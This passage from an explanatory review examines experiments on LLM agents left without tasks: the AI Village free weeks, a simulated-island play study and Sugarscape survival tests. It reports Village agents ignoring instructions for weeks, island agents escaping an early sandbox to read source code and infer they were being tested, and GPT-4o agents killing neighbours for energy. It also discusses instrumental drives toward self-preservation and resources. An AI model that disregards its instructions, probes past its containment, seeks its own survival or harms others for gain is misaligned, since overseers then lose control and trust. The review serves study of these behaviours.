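Szeider describes the patterns as stable and specific to each model. He attributes the projects of GPT-5 and o3 to training that favours completing tasks, and describes Opus's philosophical tendency as deeply embedded. The models probably do differ. If each run had drawn its pattern at random in the overall proportions of 7, 4 and 7 out of 18, all three runs of a given model would match about 13% of the time, and this would happen for three or more of the six models only about 3% of the time.

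That calculation treats the runs as independent samples of what a model might do, and the temperature setting makes this doubtful. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature. Suppose a model's first choice is between starting a project, at 60%, and reflecting on itself, at 40%, when T = 1. At T = 0.2, the setting for Opus, the probabilities become 88% and 12%. At T = 0.1, the setting for o3, they become 98% and 2%. If that one choice determined the whole run, three runs would all be projects 22% of the time at T = 1 but 95% of the time at T = 0.1, so a slight tendency would look like a fixed disposition.

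But low temperature can't be the whole explanation. Grok 4 ran at 0, where the model should always take its most probable token, and still produced one run of each kind. Commercial services don't reproduce their outputs exactly, even at 0, and the operator was a person whose answers could vary. Repeating the study at a temperature of 1 would show how uniform GPT-5, o3 and Opus remain.

The operator's answers may have sustained the agents' philosophising. The three models that turned inward in every run sent between 5.3 and 8.3 messages per run, while the other three sent at most 2.3. Agents that are philosophising may have more to ask, but the Gemini agent also took its subject from the operator's answers, and the Opus agent took its conclusion from them. Removing the message tool would help separate these two explanations.

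Szeider's prompt in effect told the agent to explore, so an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying, and the loop gave it no way to stop. The results therefore show which kind of exploration each model tends to produce when told to explore, but provide little evidence about whether it would explore without being told.

Kozachek and Srivastava carried out 1,800 open-ended runs of ten models in public-service folders, using bare prompts, a temperature of 0.7 and a set of actions that included finishing. Only 18.7% of the runs produced a file or a self-chosen task. Claude Sonnet 4, which was also in Szeider's study, kept up self-experiments or philosophy for ten cycles in Szeider's loop. In the folders it produced something in 32.2% of runs, and typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. In one run under "Do what you want." it stated that its understanding was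 complete and finished at turn 9. The two studies differ in several ways, but Claude Sonnet 4 clearly didn't respond to every open-ended prompt with sustained self-inquiry.

Some differences between models persisted in the folders. The share of runs in which a model produced something ranged from zero for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, and the ranking was similar in a nearly empty sandbox (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the same order). When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one scenario, they had to replace Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5, but nine of ten models kept their most common outcome. These habits aren't very impressive as goals. Apertus, for example, wrote only boilerplate, such as "hello world" files, in more than half of its open-ended runs.

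Small changes in wording didn't change the kind of output, but they greatly changed how often it appeared. Across several rewordings of the same invitation, Llama-3.1-8B produced something in 30% to 100% of runs. In the education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original sentence, in none with one rewording and in all of them with another. Szeider used a single prompt, which can't reveal this variation.

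The folders also make it harder to test for a drive by whether an agent stops. Most of the open-ended runs went on to the limit without producing a file, even though the agents could finish at any time. An agent that keeps going may just have failed to use the exit.

The slides for Szeider's later lecture, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026), describe the same 18 runs and then his separate test of self-reports. They also quote Claude Haiku, which wasn't one of the six models, comparing its constraints to the shape of a violin, but don't give the number of Haiku runs. One slide's claim that "whatever emerges comes from the model" is too strong, given the exploration prompt and the operator's part in the Gemini and Opus runs.

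### The Game of Life and the to-do app

An agent can do more with a clean computer than with a notebook. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (2026), the software engineer Changkun Ou describes a loop in which an agent chose a goal, carried it out, restarted and chose another goal based on what the last round had left behind. Over 42 iterations each, Claude built Conway's Game of Life and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app. Ou restarted the experiment on fresh machines "multiple times", and the themes stayed the same each time, although Claude's programming language changed.

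From the second round on, the agent found a half-built program on the computer, and extending it was the obvious next step, so the 42 iterations are not 42 separate choices. Only the restarts test whether the model would choose the same project again, and Ou doesn't say how many there were, which makes it hard to judge how much confidence the result deserves. The loop also required a new goal every round, so the agent could not decide that the app was finished.

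By the end, both programs were nearly unmaintainable. Claude had put everything into one file of tens of thousands of lines, while Codex had split its app into separate parts so early that their connections became impossible to follow. An agent that wanted a good to-do app would presumably have stopped adding to it, or at least spent some rounds on repairs. The agents seem instead to have been adding features out of habit, which the loop sustained by repeatedly prompting them for more.

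Ou explains each choice as a sample from the outputs that training made likely for that model. The to-do app is a standard beginner's exercise, so it needs little further explanation. He finds Claude's choice of the Game of Life more intriguing and suggests that it may reflect a preference for self-sustaining systems, since the game runs by itself with no outside goal.

Another possible explanation is that the Game of Life is a convenient program to write when nobody has asked for one, because it is short, famous and complete without a user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a 67-line version during a free week in the AI Village, described below, to check that it could paste code into an editor without errors. It evidently chose the program because it was small and familiar. An experimenter could test this explanation by asking several models to "write any program" and counting how often each one produces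 the Game of Life. If Claude did so as often in a single reply as in free sessions, we would not need to explain the project by what Claude pursues when free.

Ou also gave Claude a guideline to spend about 80% of its effort on consolidating existing work and 20% on exploring. Without it, Claude kept adding displays, controls and statistics to the simulator. With the guideline, Claude moved on to more advanced mathematical variants and began to explore versions in continuous space. Both runs started from the same point, so their shared theme adds little evidence of a preference. The one-sentence guideline apparently changed the direction of the whole project, but Ou describes only one comparison, so the difference may not hold up.

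Ou acknowledges that the trials were limited because he used the same model versions throughout and didn't control the temperature. He also points out that a computer with a terminal already suggests writing code, and that the design didn't allow for composing music or doing nothing.

### An agent instructed to invent tasks

In another experiment, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, tools for reading, writing and listing files. The prompt encouraged the agent to be curious and told it to propose a task if the user gave none. A short system message reminded it to do so just before that step. Since the agent was told to propose tasks, it chose only their content.

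When run repeatedly without a user, the agent made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute the list to the training data, where such exercises are common. They give no counts, so it isn't clear how often each task appeared.

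The agent often repeated itself, partly because its notes were incomplete. Between runs, it kept only what it had chosen to write in a memory file. Sometimes it failed to record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then generated the same task in the next run. The tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together.

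The agent repeated tasks because it had no record of finishing them, though an observer who saw only the outputs might mistake this for persistence. Ou's agents, by contrast, continued their projects because the whole project was on the computer at the start of each round.

The agent's curiosity also depended on the prompt. It explored its folder only when encouraged to, and even then it often got stuck reading the same files, much as Kozachek and Srivastava's agents did. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice sensibly, but it didn't save the feedback, so the effect soon disappeared.

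### Free weeks in the AI Village

The longest record of agents choosing their own goals comes from the AI Village, a public project in which models from several developers share a group chat. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith) reports that each agent has its own computer with internet access, and that a program keeps calling the model during opening hours. About every 40 actions, the program prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember, and these notes carry over from one goal to the next. The organisers usually set a new goal on Mondays and include a reminder of it in the system prompt, so in a week when the agents choose their own goals, the prompt presumably keeps reminding them to choose one.

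AI Digest, which runs the project, publishes a summary of each period. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors. In eight of the summarized periods, the agents were on holiday or chose for themselves what to do.

| Start | Hours | Main activities |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | 8 | A 160-sentence science-fiction story, then plans for a 100-person event |
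| 19 June 2025 | 13 | Rotating leadership; Gemini 2.5 Pro debugging a web browser |
| 16 July 2025 | 4 | Repairs to the agents' T-shirt shops; a role-playing game led by o3 |
| 13 August 2025 | 9 | An environmental data project with a form the agents couldn't share |
| 25 August 2025 | 15 | The number puzzle 2048, a newsletter, lists of supposed software faults |
| 6 October 2025 | 15 | Computer art, a news digest, a bot for NASA pictures, an archive of AI papers |
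| 8 December 2025 | 20 | Philosophical letters, sorting e-mail, dashboards, more lists of faults |
| 16 February 2026 | 16 | Archives, essays, a handbook and a timeline about the Village itself |

Much of what the agents did continued earlier assignments. The T-shirt shops came from a sales competition that had just ended, and AI Digest's (2025) message announcing the results told the agents that the shops would remain and that they could do what they liked with them. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes Claude Opus 4 playing the game 2048 for part of the late August week, right after a week when the assigned goal was to complete as many games as possible. An agent whose prompt still contains notes about a recent goal can easily choose to continue it when asked what it would like to do next.

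In the October message, the organiser tried to prevent some of these habits by asking the agents to avoid documents, spreadsheets and reports of supposed bugs (AI Digest, *Choose your own goal!*, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer art. GPT-5 archived research papers and checked each file's digital fingerprint, while o3 spent the week trying to get its NASA bot to run.

Claude Opus 4.1 is the most interesting case because it had philosophised in all three of Szeider's runs. In the Village it surveyed online learning courses, wrote a framework for AI governance and a history of the Village, and built a timeline of AI development. This was mostly project work, though two of the projects were documents of the kind the organiser had asked it to avoid. The organiser had also reminded the agents that they had computers and the whole internet, which favours projects. So the tendency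 to philosophise that looked uniform in Szeider's loop didn't dominate when the same model had different tools and was among other agents. GPT-5 and o3 built things in both settings, but this is less informative because nearly every agent in the Village was building something.

In December, the organiser asked the agents for entirely new goals. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to write philosophical letters to people. Opus also corresponded with other copies of Claude about consciousness and published a piece about different kinds of AI identity. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 worked on emptying their inboxes. This resembles Szeider's division between Claude and OpenAI's models. However, the organiser had suggested emptying the inboxes as a "side-quest" and had mentioned that people were writing to some of the agents. The message could therefore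 have prompted either activity, and the models differed in which one they chose.

By February 2026 the agents were far more productive. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays on problems such as coordination and forgetting. A group of agents expanded a log of the Village's history to 487 events, and a handbook grew from 7 sections to more than 45 in a day. The organiser had urged them "not to sleep, wait, or monitor" and to keep performing actions, so the amount of activity is not evidence of restlessness.

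Even with internet access, many of the agents wrote about themselves and their colleagues. Their memory limits may explain part of this. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes Village agents leaving essays, handoff notes and even poems for their future versions, and keeping an archive extends that routine. The opening message had also announced the retirement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 293 days in the Village, which gave the agents an obvious reason to write retrospectives.

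Counting only unprompted actions wouldn't remove such influences. *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with six agents on the chat service Discord, classed a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. Spontaneous messages rose steeply after the researchers reframed the set-up. This was one of several changes, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate its effect from the agents' own development.

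### Habits that survived an instruction

A few of the Village agents' habits are harder to explain by the current week's message. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set out to document every "platform instability" it had encountered. The organiser repeatedly told the agents that most of these faults were their own mistakes, and in October he asked them to stop reporting the faults. In December, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were compiling an "Atlas of Friction", with entries such as "The Toast Blockade".

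This behaviour persisted for months and against instructions, as a standing drive would, but the AI Village team's review of 2025 suggests a simpler cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded repeated errors in its memory, so it came to expect that the next misplaced click would also be a fault in the system. Gemini 3 Pro had a separate memory but could read Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints in the chat. When the organiser explained the mistake again in December, one of the Gemini agents wrote that documenting friction was "a waste of time" and changed course. That response makes sense if the aim had been to warn others about real faults, since the explanation made the catalogue worthless, but it could also have been ordinary obedience. Gemini 3 Pro replaced the project with a "User Guide to a Stable Reality", so it kept writing guides and systems after the original reason for doing so had gone.

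GPT-5 and o3 are the clearest case of a habit displacing an assigned task. According to the same review, they neglected the organisers' goals for weeks at a time to work on spreadsheets. A preference for spreadsheets would explain this, but so would memory notes full of spreadsheet work, which the models reread at every call. The later GPT-5.2 hadn't shown o3's habit, so the cause isn't a fixed feature of OpenAI's models.

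The review acknowledges that the Village can't settle such questions, because it normally runs one copy of each model with one continuous memory. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception. Binksmith and his colleagues ran a second copy in a different scaffold to see whether their own was holding the model back, and found the two copies about equally competent. During the free week in February, both chose to write about the Village, but on different projects. The second copy contributed more than 20 historical documents to an archive, while the original worked with a researcher at the University of Manchester on an article inviting other people to design AI villages. One pair is too few to tell whether the scaffold, the memories or chance made the difference. A much better test would start ten copies with empty memories and another ten with the notes of an established agent.

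## What did agents do when left on a simulated island?

Unlike the AI Village, the island study that Cloos and colleagues published in October 2026 used thirteen copies of the same model. Each started with the same nearly empty notebook on the same simulated island and stayed there alone for thirty hours. The researchers recorded every action, compared the runs, and tested what the agents had learned. They also published the prompts and the message that kept the agents going, both of which matter a good deal.

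### The island and the notebook

The agents, all called Eko, ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, using the model Claude Opus 4.7. On their project page, Cloos and colleagues describe a 110-metre island with flat-topped hills of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The tallest hill is a narrow column called the Spire, which is too high to reach with a simple jump from its neighbour.

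The agents observed the island through text rather than pictures, with the name, position, size, orientation, shape and colour of every object listed. They had six commands: move to a position, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. Objects that fell into the sea were gone until the next reset, but an agent that walked off the edge reappeared at the centre. Up to eight new cubes appeared if the rock landed hard enough, a mechanic the researchers had built in for the agents to find.

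The thirty hours were split into thirty one-hour sessions. Between sessions, the scaffold restored the island and cleared the conversation but kept the agent's files. One file recorded events, and another held techniques and beliefs. At the start of each session, the scaffold copied the whole second file and a one-line summary of every event into the prompt.

Besides the opening "Begin", the agent received a system prompt. The prompt told it that it was "a being living in your world" and should adopt the persona in a file called SOUL.md, which described it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Cloos and colleagues accurately describe their instruction as minimal, with no specific task, reward or activity, but they are also accurate when they write elsewhere that they "ask it to be curious and to explore".

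### One agent's thirty hours

Agent 9 first tried to climb the Spire. It kept getting stuck against the hillsides, so it set eight cubes in a circle around its starting point, put the ring in the middle and called it a stone henge. In the second hour, it discovered that the rock could be placed, contrary to a belief it had recorded. It carried the rock up the hill next to the Spire, stacked two cubes on it, climbed the stack and jumped across.

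In the third hour, the agent found that throwing the rock produced new cubes. In the fourth hour, it used nineteen of these and the original twelve to spell EKO on the ground, then climbed a hill to look at its name from above. In the fifth hour, it threw the ring to see how far it would go and lost it in the sea. It built a heart of cubes as a memorial.

The ring returned with the next reset. In the tenth hour, the agent laid it on a hilltop as a basketball hoop, threw two cubes through it, and missed a longer shot by six metres. In the eleventh, it arranged ten cubes as bowling pins and knocked seven out of place with the rock. Later that hour it tried to wear the ring, but the simulator prevented it from placing an object on its own body. So the agent put the ring where it knew that it would itself reappear, walked off the edge of the island, and came back standing inside the ring.

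From the fifteenth hour on, the agent laid out a large figure on the ground in nearly every session. These included a spiral galaxy, four constellations, a solar system and a sundial, although it noted that the world had no shadows. It also counted how many objects it could see from one spot, and announced records of 29, 30, 32, 37 and 39 before discovering that there were only 39 to see.

The second half of the run was more repetitive than this variety suggests. Each session began with the same pile of cubes and a list of everything the agent had built, and the agent chose a shape missing from the list. From hour 19 to hour 22, its figures had five-fold, three-fold, six-fold and eight-fold symmetry. Agent 12 did much the same in twenty-five consecutive sessions, with shapes such as a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. The cubes prompted building and the list prevented repeats, which is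 enough to produce a new figure every hour.

The thirteen runs turned out differently. Eight agents reached the Spire, one in its second hour and another only in its thirtieth. Four built towers of ten or more cubes. Agent 12 never stood on a raised platform, because it had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and advised its future self not to try. All thirteen agents had the same parameters and starting files, so agent 12's devotion to drawing can't be a fixed product of training. Small chance differences early on, preserved in the notes, probably led the agents to behave differently. Any drive left by training would have to show in what the runs had in common, but those similarities could also come from the persona and the cubes, which all the runs shared.

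### Four signatures of play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four features that theorists such as the historian Johan Huizinga use to define play. One is inventing unnecessary rules, as when agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to circle it by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground. Another is returning to an activity in altered form. The same agent started by throwing and catching a cube, and in later sessions added new heights, timing rules and extra objects until it was juggling. As an example of make-believe, they cite agent 10, which laid out a clock face and, at 16:00 real time, stood at four o'clock as the hour hand.

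The remaining feature is doing something for its own sake, without much attachment to goals. The most detailed example is Agent 10's juggling record. The agent wrote a program to juggle two cubes, and the program reported fifty successful cycles in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that it had been grabbing each cube again within about 0.08 seconds of releasing it. It cancelled the record, added a pause, and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

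Nobody had asked for the record or the correction. But the notebook came with instructions to separate verified claims from hypotheses and to rewrite a belief as soon as it was disproven. A coding assistant has probably also learned to check whether its programs did what they reported. Either would explain the correction, even if the agent didn't particularly care about juggling.

The agents also kept building things they knew the next reset would erase. Agent 1 took a last walk through a field of scattered cubes because it would all be gone in the next session. This resembles the test of making an outcome worthless, and it suggests that the agents weren't trying to build something that would last. Cloos and colleagues interpret such cases as activity for its own sake. But a habit would also continue after its outcome lost value, and the agents may have valued the entry in their notes, which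 did survive the reset.

To count such episodes, Cloos and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts and event records of one run at a time. They told it to find visible physical activity that clearly showed at least one of the four features, and that finding none was acceptable. It found 495 episodes in the thirteen Claude runs, or about 38 per run. Agent 9 had 37. The instructions also asked for an exhaustive report with informative titles, written like the notes of an attentive observer of animals, which probably encouraged generous descriptions. One title is roughly "A sundial that counts hours which never change", for an episode that might be described more plainly as the agent placing twelve cubes in a circle.

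A second exercise compared thirteen runs each from three sizes of Claude, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Cloos and colleagues cut Opus's runs to ten hours to match the others. The judge, Claude Opus 5, read one run from each model with the names removed and rated every episode from 0 to 100 on each feature. Worked examples set the scale. For invented rules, moving a ball towards a target scores 0, requiring exactly three bounces before each attempt scores 50, and a full game with a boundary, a throwing line and a winning condition scores 100. When the researchers added up each agent's scores, Opus's totals were about five times Haiku's on every feature, with Sonnet in between.

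A sum doesn't separate how much an agent played from how strongly each episode showed a feature, since ten episodes rated 50 count the same as five rated 100. The sum also depends on skill, because an agent that can't place a cube reliably can't set up bowling pins. On the scale for the last feature, an agent scores 50 if it adjusts a wobbly tower until it stands, and 100 if it turns a stable tower into a bridge even though it has enough pieces to build higher. This measures flexibility about goals, so an agent that drifts from one thing to another could score well without doing anything for its own sake.

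### Testing what the agents had learned

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent an hour in a fresh copy of the island and replaced "Begin" with an assigned goal. Thirteen newcomers with blank notebooks received the same goals.

| Assigned goal | Agents with thirty hours' experience | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
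| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 cubes | Similar overall; every tower was taller than 4 cubes |

If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 to 2 in the first test would occur about 4% of the time. The differences in the second and third tests are in the same direction, so the agents almost certainly learned something useful.

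The model's parameters never changed, so whatever the agents had learned had to be in their files. Cloos and colleagues checked this by deleting every mention of one belief from an agent's notes and comparing the edited agent with the original. They ran each version five times on every goal, for one hour per run. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers, so building more requires breaking new cubes off the rock. Without its notes on that technique, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, and its other scores didn't change. Agent 7 had wrongly noted that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Deleting that belief made its tallest tower significantly taller.

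The third deletion concerned a discovery that surprised the researchers. Agent 1 had thrown a cube during a jump and seen it rise to a height of 32.24, about six metres more than it expected. It guessed that the cube had picked up some of its own upward speed. If so, a throw while falling should go lower than a throw from standing, and it did, reaching 16.27 against 19.55. The simulator's code contains this rule:

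v_object = s·d + 6·y + 0.35·v_body

Here s is the chosen throwing speed, up to 10, d is the direction, y points straight up, and v_body is the agent's own velocity. A cube thrown straight up at full strength by a standing agent leaves at 10 + 6 = 16 metres per second. If the agent were rising at 10 metres per second, the cube would leave at 19.5. OpenAI's Codex added the last term when it wrote the code, and the researchers hadn't asked for it or known it was there.

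Six of the thirteen Opus agents made this discovery. No Haiku or Sonnet agent did, but those agents had only ten hours, and just three Opus agents made it within that time, so the difference could easily be chance. When Cloos and colleagues deleted the technique from agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a cube onto the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other test, perhaps because it went back to placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

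The deletions involved three agents and four goals, which makes twelve comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce 0.6 significant differences on average, and the researchers describe four. But the five runs repeat tests of a single notebook, so they show that notebook's effects, not how often agents acquire one like it.

These results are good evidence of learning, but they don't show a motive. The agents had assigned goals in every test, and the deletions removed information they needed to reach those goals. If someone copied agent 2's note about the rock into a newcomer's file, the newcomer would probably build more towers, but the note wouldn't give it a wish to throw rocks. To look for a motive, the researchers could delete the record of an activity instead of a technique and then leave the agent alone again. If agent 12 lost every mention of its drawings and still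 spent its sessions drawing, while newcomers usually did other things, something besides the visible list would have to be sustaining the habit.

The tests also don't show that play in particular was useful. The newcomers had spent no time on the island, so the comparison measures the value of experience. Agents told to spend thirty hours measuring the island's physics might have done even better. Nathan Cloos told ČT24, Czech Television's news service, that the improvement is causal evidence that this play shares some basic mechanisms with human and animal play. The deletions establish a causal link between particular notes and particular skills, but without a group that gained its experience another way, the role of play remains uncertain. Cloos also said that Eko learns far more efficiently than agents trained by reinforcement learning, in thirty hours instead of thousands of years. That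 comparison leaves out the enormous amount of text Claude had already trained on.

### What kept the agents going

The model often ended its turn as if it had finished. It then received the prompt "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The system prompt included a warning about these messages and an instruction not to waste time in an endless loop of replies.

Some agents fell into such loops. Agent 9, the one that replied with full stops, had just written in hour 17 that it was resting on the edge of its galaxy. Agents 11 and 12 also spent time doing nothing. Cloos and colleagues label these periods as resting because the transcripts often describe them as deliberate breaks. They merge any stretch shorter than five minutes into a neighbouring activity, so the published timelines probably leave out many short pauses.

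Idling was a bigger problem before the researchers introduced hourly resets. They had relied on the coding assistant's usual method of summarising a conversation when it grows too long, but after a few hours the agents became less active and often got stuck in idling loops. Resets may have helped by clearing the repetitive text from the context, or by providing a tidy island and another "Begin". Resetting only the conversation or only the island would show which matters more.

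The idling is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to explore, because the agents still had plenty to find on the island. After thirty hours, five of the thirteen had never reached the Spire, and seven hadn't discovered what throwing during a jump does. The idling could still come from a technical problem with long contexts that interrupts an agent whatever its aims.

The continuation messages may also have produced some of the behaviour that the judge counted as play. The judge looked for activities that an agent could have considered complete but voluntarily took up again in a new form. However, an agent that has finished and is told not to stop has few options besides starting something new. In its fifth hour, agent 1 twice declared the session finished, then announced a new project, a garden of cubes on a hilltop. In hour 24, agent 9 repeatedly announced that it was finished, then decided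 to leave a small mark and built a monument. A test that allowed agents to stop would show whether they resumed voluntarily, but the thirteen main runs had no exit command.

### Removing the persona and changing the model

Cloos and colleagues tested the persona's influence by running five more Opus 4.7 agents for thirty hours without SOUL.md. They also cut their own additions to the system prompt to little more than the location of the workspace and how to reach the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the agents evidently didn't need to be told they were curious in order to build, climb and experiment.

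But five runs may be too few to detect a moderate effect. If an activity appeared in 90% of runs with the persona and 60% without it, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing it in at least four of the five persona-free runs. The comparison also covers only whether agents recorded an activity at least once, not how long they spent on it. The catalogue of play episodes doesn't include these five runs, so it can't show whether the rules and make-believe were as common without the persona.

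Much of the original guidance stayed in place, including the hourly resets, the continuation messages and the notebook with its instructions. Those instructions suggest labelling beliefs as hypotheses and noting what would confirm or refute them, which is close to an instruction to run experiments. Removing SOUL.md probably does eliminate one source of the excited tone. That file permits swearing and gives "holy shit" as an example, so the agents' use of the phrase when an experiment worked is poor evidence of excitement.

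The other change was to the model, with five agents using GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code. They had the full system prompt and the same persona, but they did a much narrower range of things. Only one GPT agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT agents spent more time resting or editing their files than acting on the island. The catalogue lists 75 episodes of play for the GPT agents and 112 for the Kimi agents, or 15 and about 22 per run.

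So Claude didn't need the persona to show its range of activities, and the persona didn't produce that range in the other models. Changing the model also meant changing the coding assistant, whose default prompt and tools may explain part of the difference. The list of activities may also favour Claude. The researchers compiled it by watching recorded runs, and it includes mandalas and basketball but not what several GPT agents did most.

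In its first hour, one GPT agent placed cubes towards the four edges of the island as markers. Each reset put them back in the central pile. According to the judge's summary, the agent carried them out again in all twenty-nine remaining sessions, walking roughly 400 metres each time, and wrote software tests that failed until the cubes were in place. When a cube settled slightly off its target, the agent recorded the new position as the correct one. Over the sessions, the markers moved outwards until some fell into the sea.

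At least two other GPT agents rebuilt arrangements of cubes after resets. One wrote a rule that its rebuilding command could start only near the centre of the island, and later made long detours to follow it. Another agent climbed hill after hill to say "Begin" at the top, apparently because it had mistaken the scaffold's opening message for something worth investigating.

The marker routine was among the most persistent behaviors in the study and took effort every hour. That persistence alone doesn't establish a standing drive, because the agent began each session with its own files describing the markers, routes and tests, which effectively served as instructions. Still, several GPT agents developed similar routines from blank notebooks, which suggests a shared tendency. It may be a habit from software work, where restoring a known state and running the tests is ordinary practice. Deleting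 the marker notes would show whether the routine could continue without them.

### Early runs outside the sandbox

In the published runs, a sandbox let each agent see only its own files and the island. In early runs that had no sandbox, some agents read the source code that defined the world, and others came across parallel runs and began interacting with them. Some inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing.

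The activity that seems natural to an agent therefore depends partly on what it can access. A coding assistant is more used to understanding a simulated world by reading its source code than by throwing rocks in it, and the sandbox removed access to the code. The sandbox also removed the clues in the folders, though a model may still suspect a test when its prompt describes it as a being on an island. That suspicion could change its behaviour in either direction.

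Cloos and colleagues recommend extra monitoring and containment while agents have this much freedom, because self-directed activity can conflict with following instructions. Their simulator records everything an agent does and lets researchers replay it.

### How much could memorised examples explain?

Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents can't simply have been replaying examples from their training, because the island was new and the agents gained knowledge there that improved their later results. The argument is convincing on this limited point. No training text could have contained the route up this Spire, and a memorised script wouldn't have led an agent to predict how a throw would change during a fall.

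The researchers' evidence rules out copying, but human writing could still have influenced the model less directly. Bowling, sundials, Orion and Stonehenge all appear in human writing, and the model could have adapted them to twelve cubes without having seen the island before. It could also have learned the general pattern of a story about a curious castaway and filled in the details from its observations. The researchers say they haven't identified what caused the behaviour. The model may have been producing a likely continuation of the text, acting out a persona or following trained habits.

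UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* reports a more cautious view from Eunice Yiu, who studies cognition at UC Berkeley. In comments to MIT Technology Review, she called the results impressive but said she would need to see more about what mental processes produced them. She thinks the models may be playing, but that the paper doesn't establish this. Cloos and colleagues deliberately describe only behaviour and leave open whether the agents experience fun. Yiu's objection applies even if one sets experience aside, because two agents can build the same heart of cubes when only one of them distinguishes a memorial from a pile of cubes.

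Cloos told ČT24 that the results show it is possible to design an agent that is curious and sets its own goals. He added that the same assistants also follow precise instructions when they receive them, so the results don't mean that agents always act of their own will.

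## Do agents without a task seek survival, resources or influence?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable AI system would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its goal was. In one of his examples, a chess-playing robot can't play while it is off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to stay on even though nobody told it to survive. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play. Influence over others is useful in the same way. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same means.

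When an agent has no task, researchers have to reverse the argument and infer a goal from the behaviour. If the agent guards its own existence or stockpiles resources, it may have a hidden goal that these would serve, and researchers can infer this without knowing what the goal is. But the inference holds only if nothing else explains the behaviour. A prompt that mentions death can lead the agent to avoid it, and a language model may be imitating the many stories in its training data about people in danger and machines that resist shutdown. The agent may also avoid death out of habit, as Burda and colleagues' curious agents learned to do in video games. An agent that doesn't protect itself may still have a hidden goal. It may have no means of protecting itself, or its goal may be so brief, such as finishing a poem, that it would gain nothing by lasting longer.

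### A world where agents can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight language models as agents in a simulated world, a 30 × 30 grid based on the 1990s simulation Sugarscape. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to produce an offspring. It gains 50 units by stepping onto an energy source, and dies if it runs out of energy. Agents can also send messages, give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take their energy. The basic prompt contains no instruction to stay alive.

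Alone on the grid, the agents looked for energy and found it. The best, GPT-4.1, gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. In a second experiment, which used only GPT-4o-mini to save money, the agents reproduced and their number grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests "intrinsic reproductive drives". However, the researchers had switched off attacking and sharing, so reproduction was one of the few actions left. A population can also grow exponentially without such a drive. If each agent has a 2% chance of reproducing at every step and none die, the population doubles about every 35 steps.

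They also compare the agents with living populations, using the energy levels at which each agent reproduced:

σ² = 1.06 μ^1.80

Here μ is an agent's average energy when it reproduced and σ² is the variance. Biologists call this kind of relationship Taylor's law. If the average doubles, the variance becomes about 3.5 times as large. It would become 4 times as large if the standard deviation were proportional to the average, as it is for many ordinary quantities, so the resemblance to biology is weak evidence about the agents' motives.

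Another experiment limited the population to 60 agents. Once energy was plentiful and the population had reached the limit, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Agents that wanted resources for some larger purpose would probably have kept collecting them, so this is slight evidence against the GPT-4.1-mini agents having one. The GPT-4o agents could have been searching for more energy or moving out of habit.

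### Attacking, sharing and a sentence about games

In their harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other, gave each 20 units of energy, and provided no energy source. They ran the test both with the usual prompt and with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attack, usual prompt | Attack, "game" | Share, usual prompt | Share, "game" |
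|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
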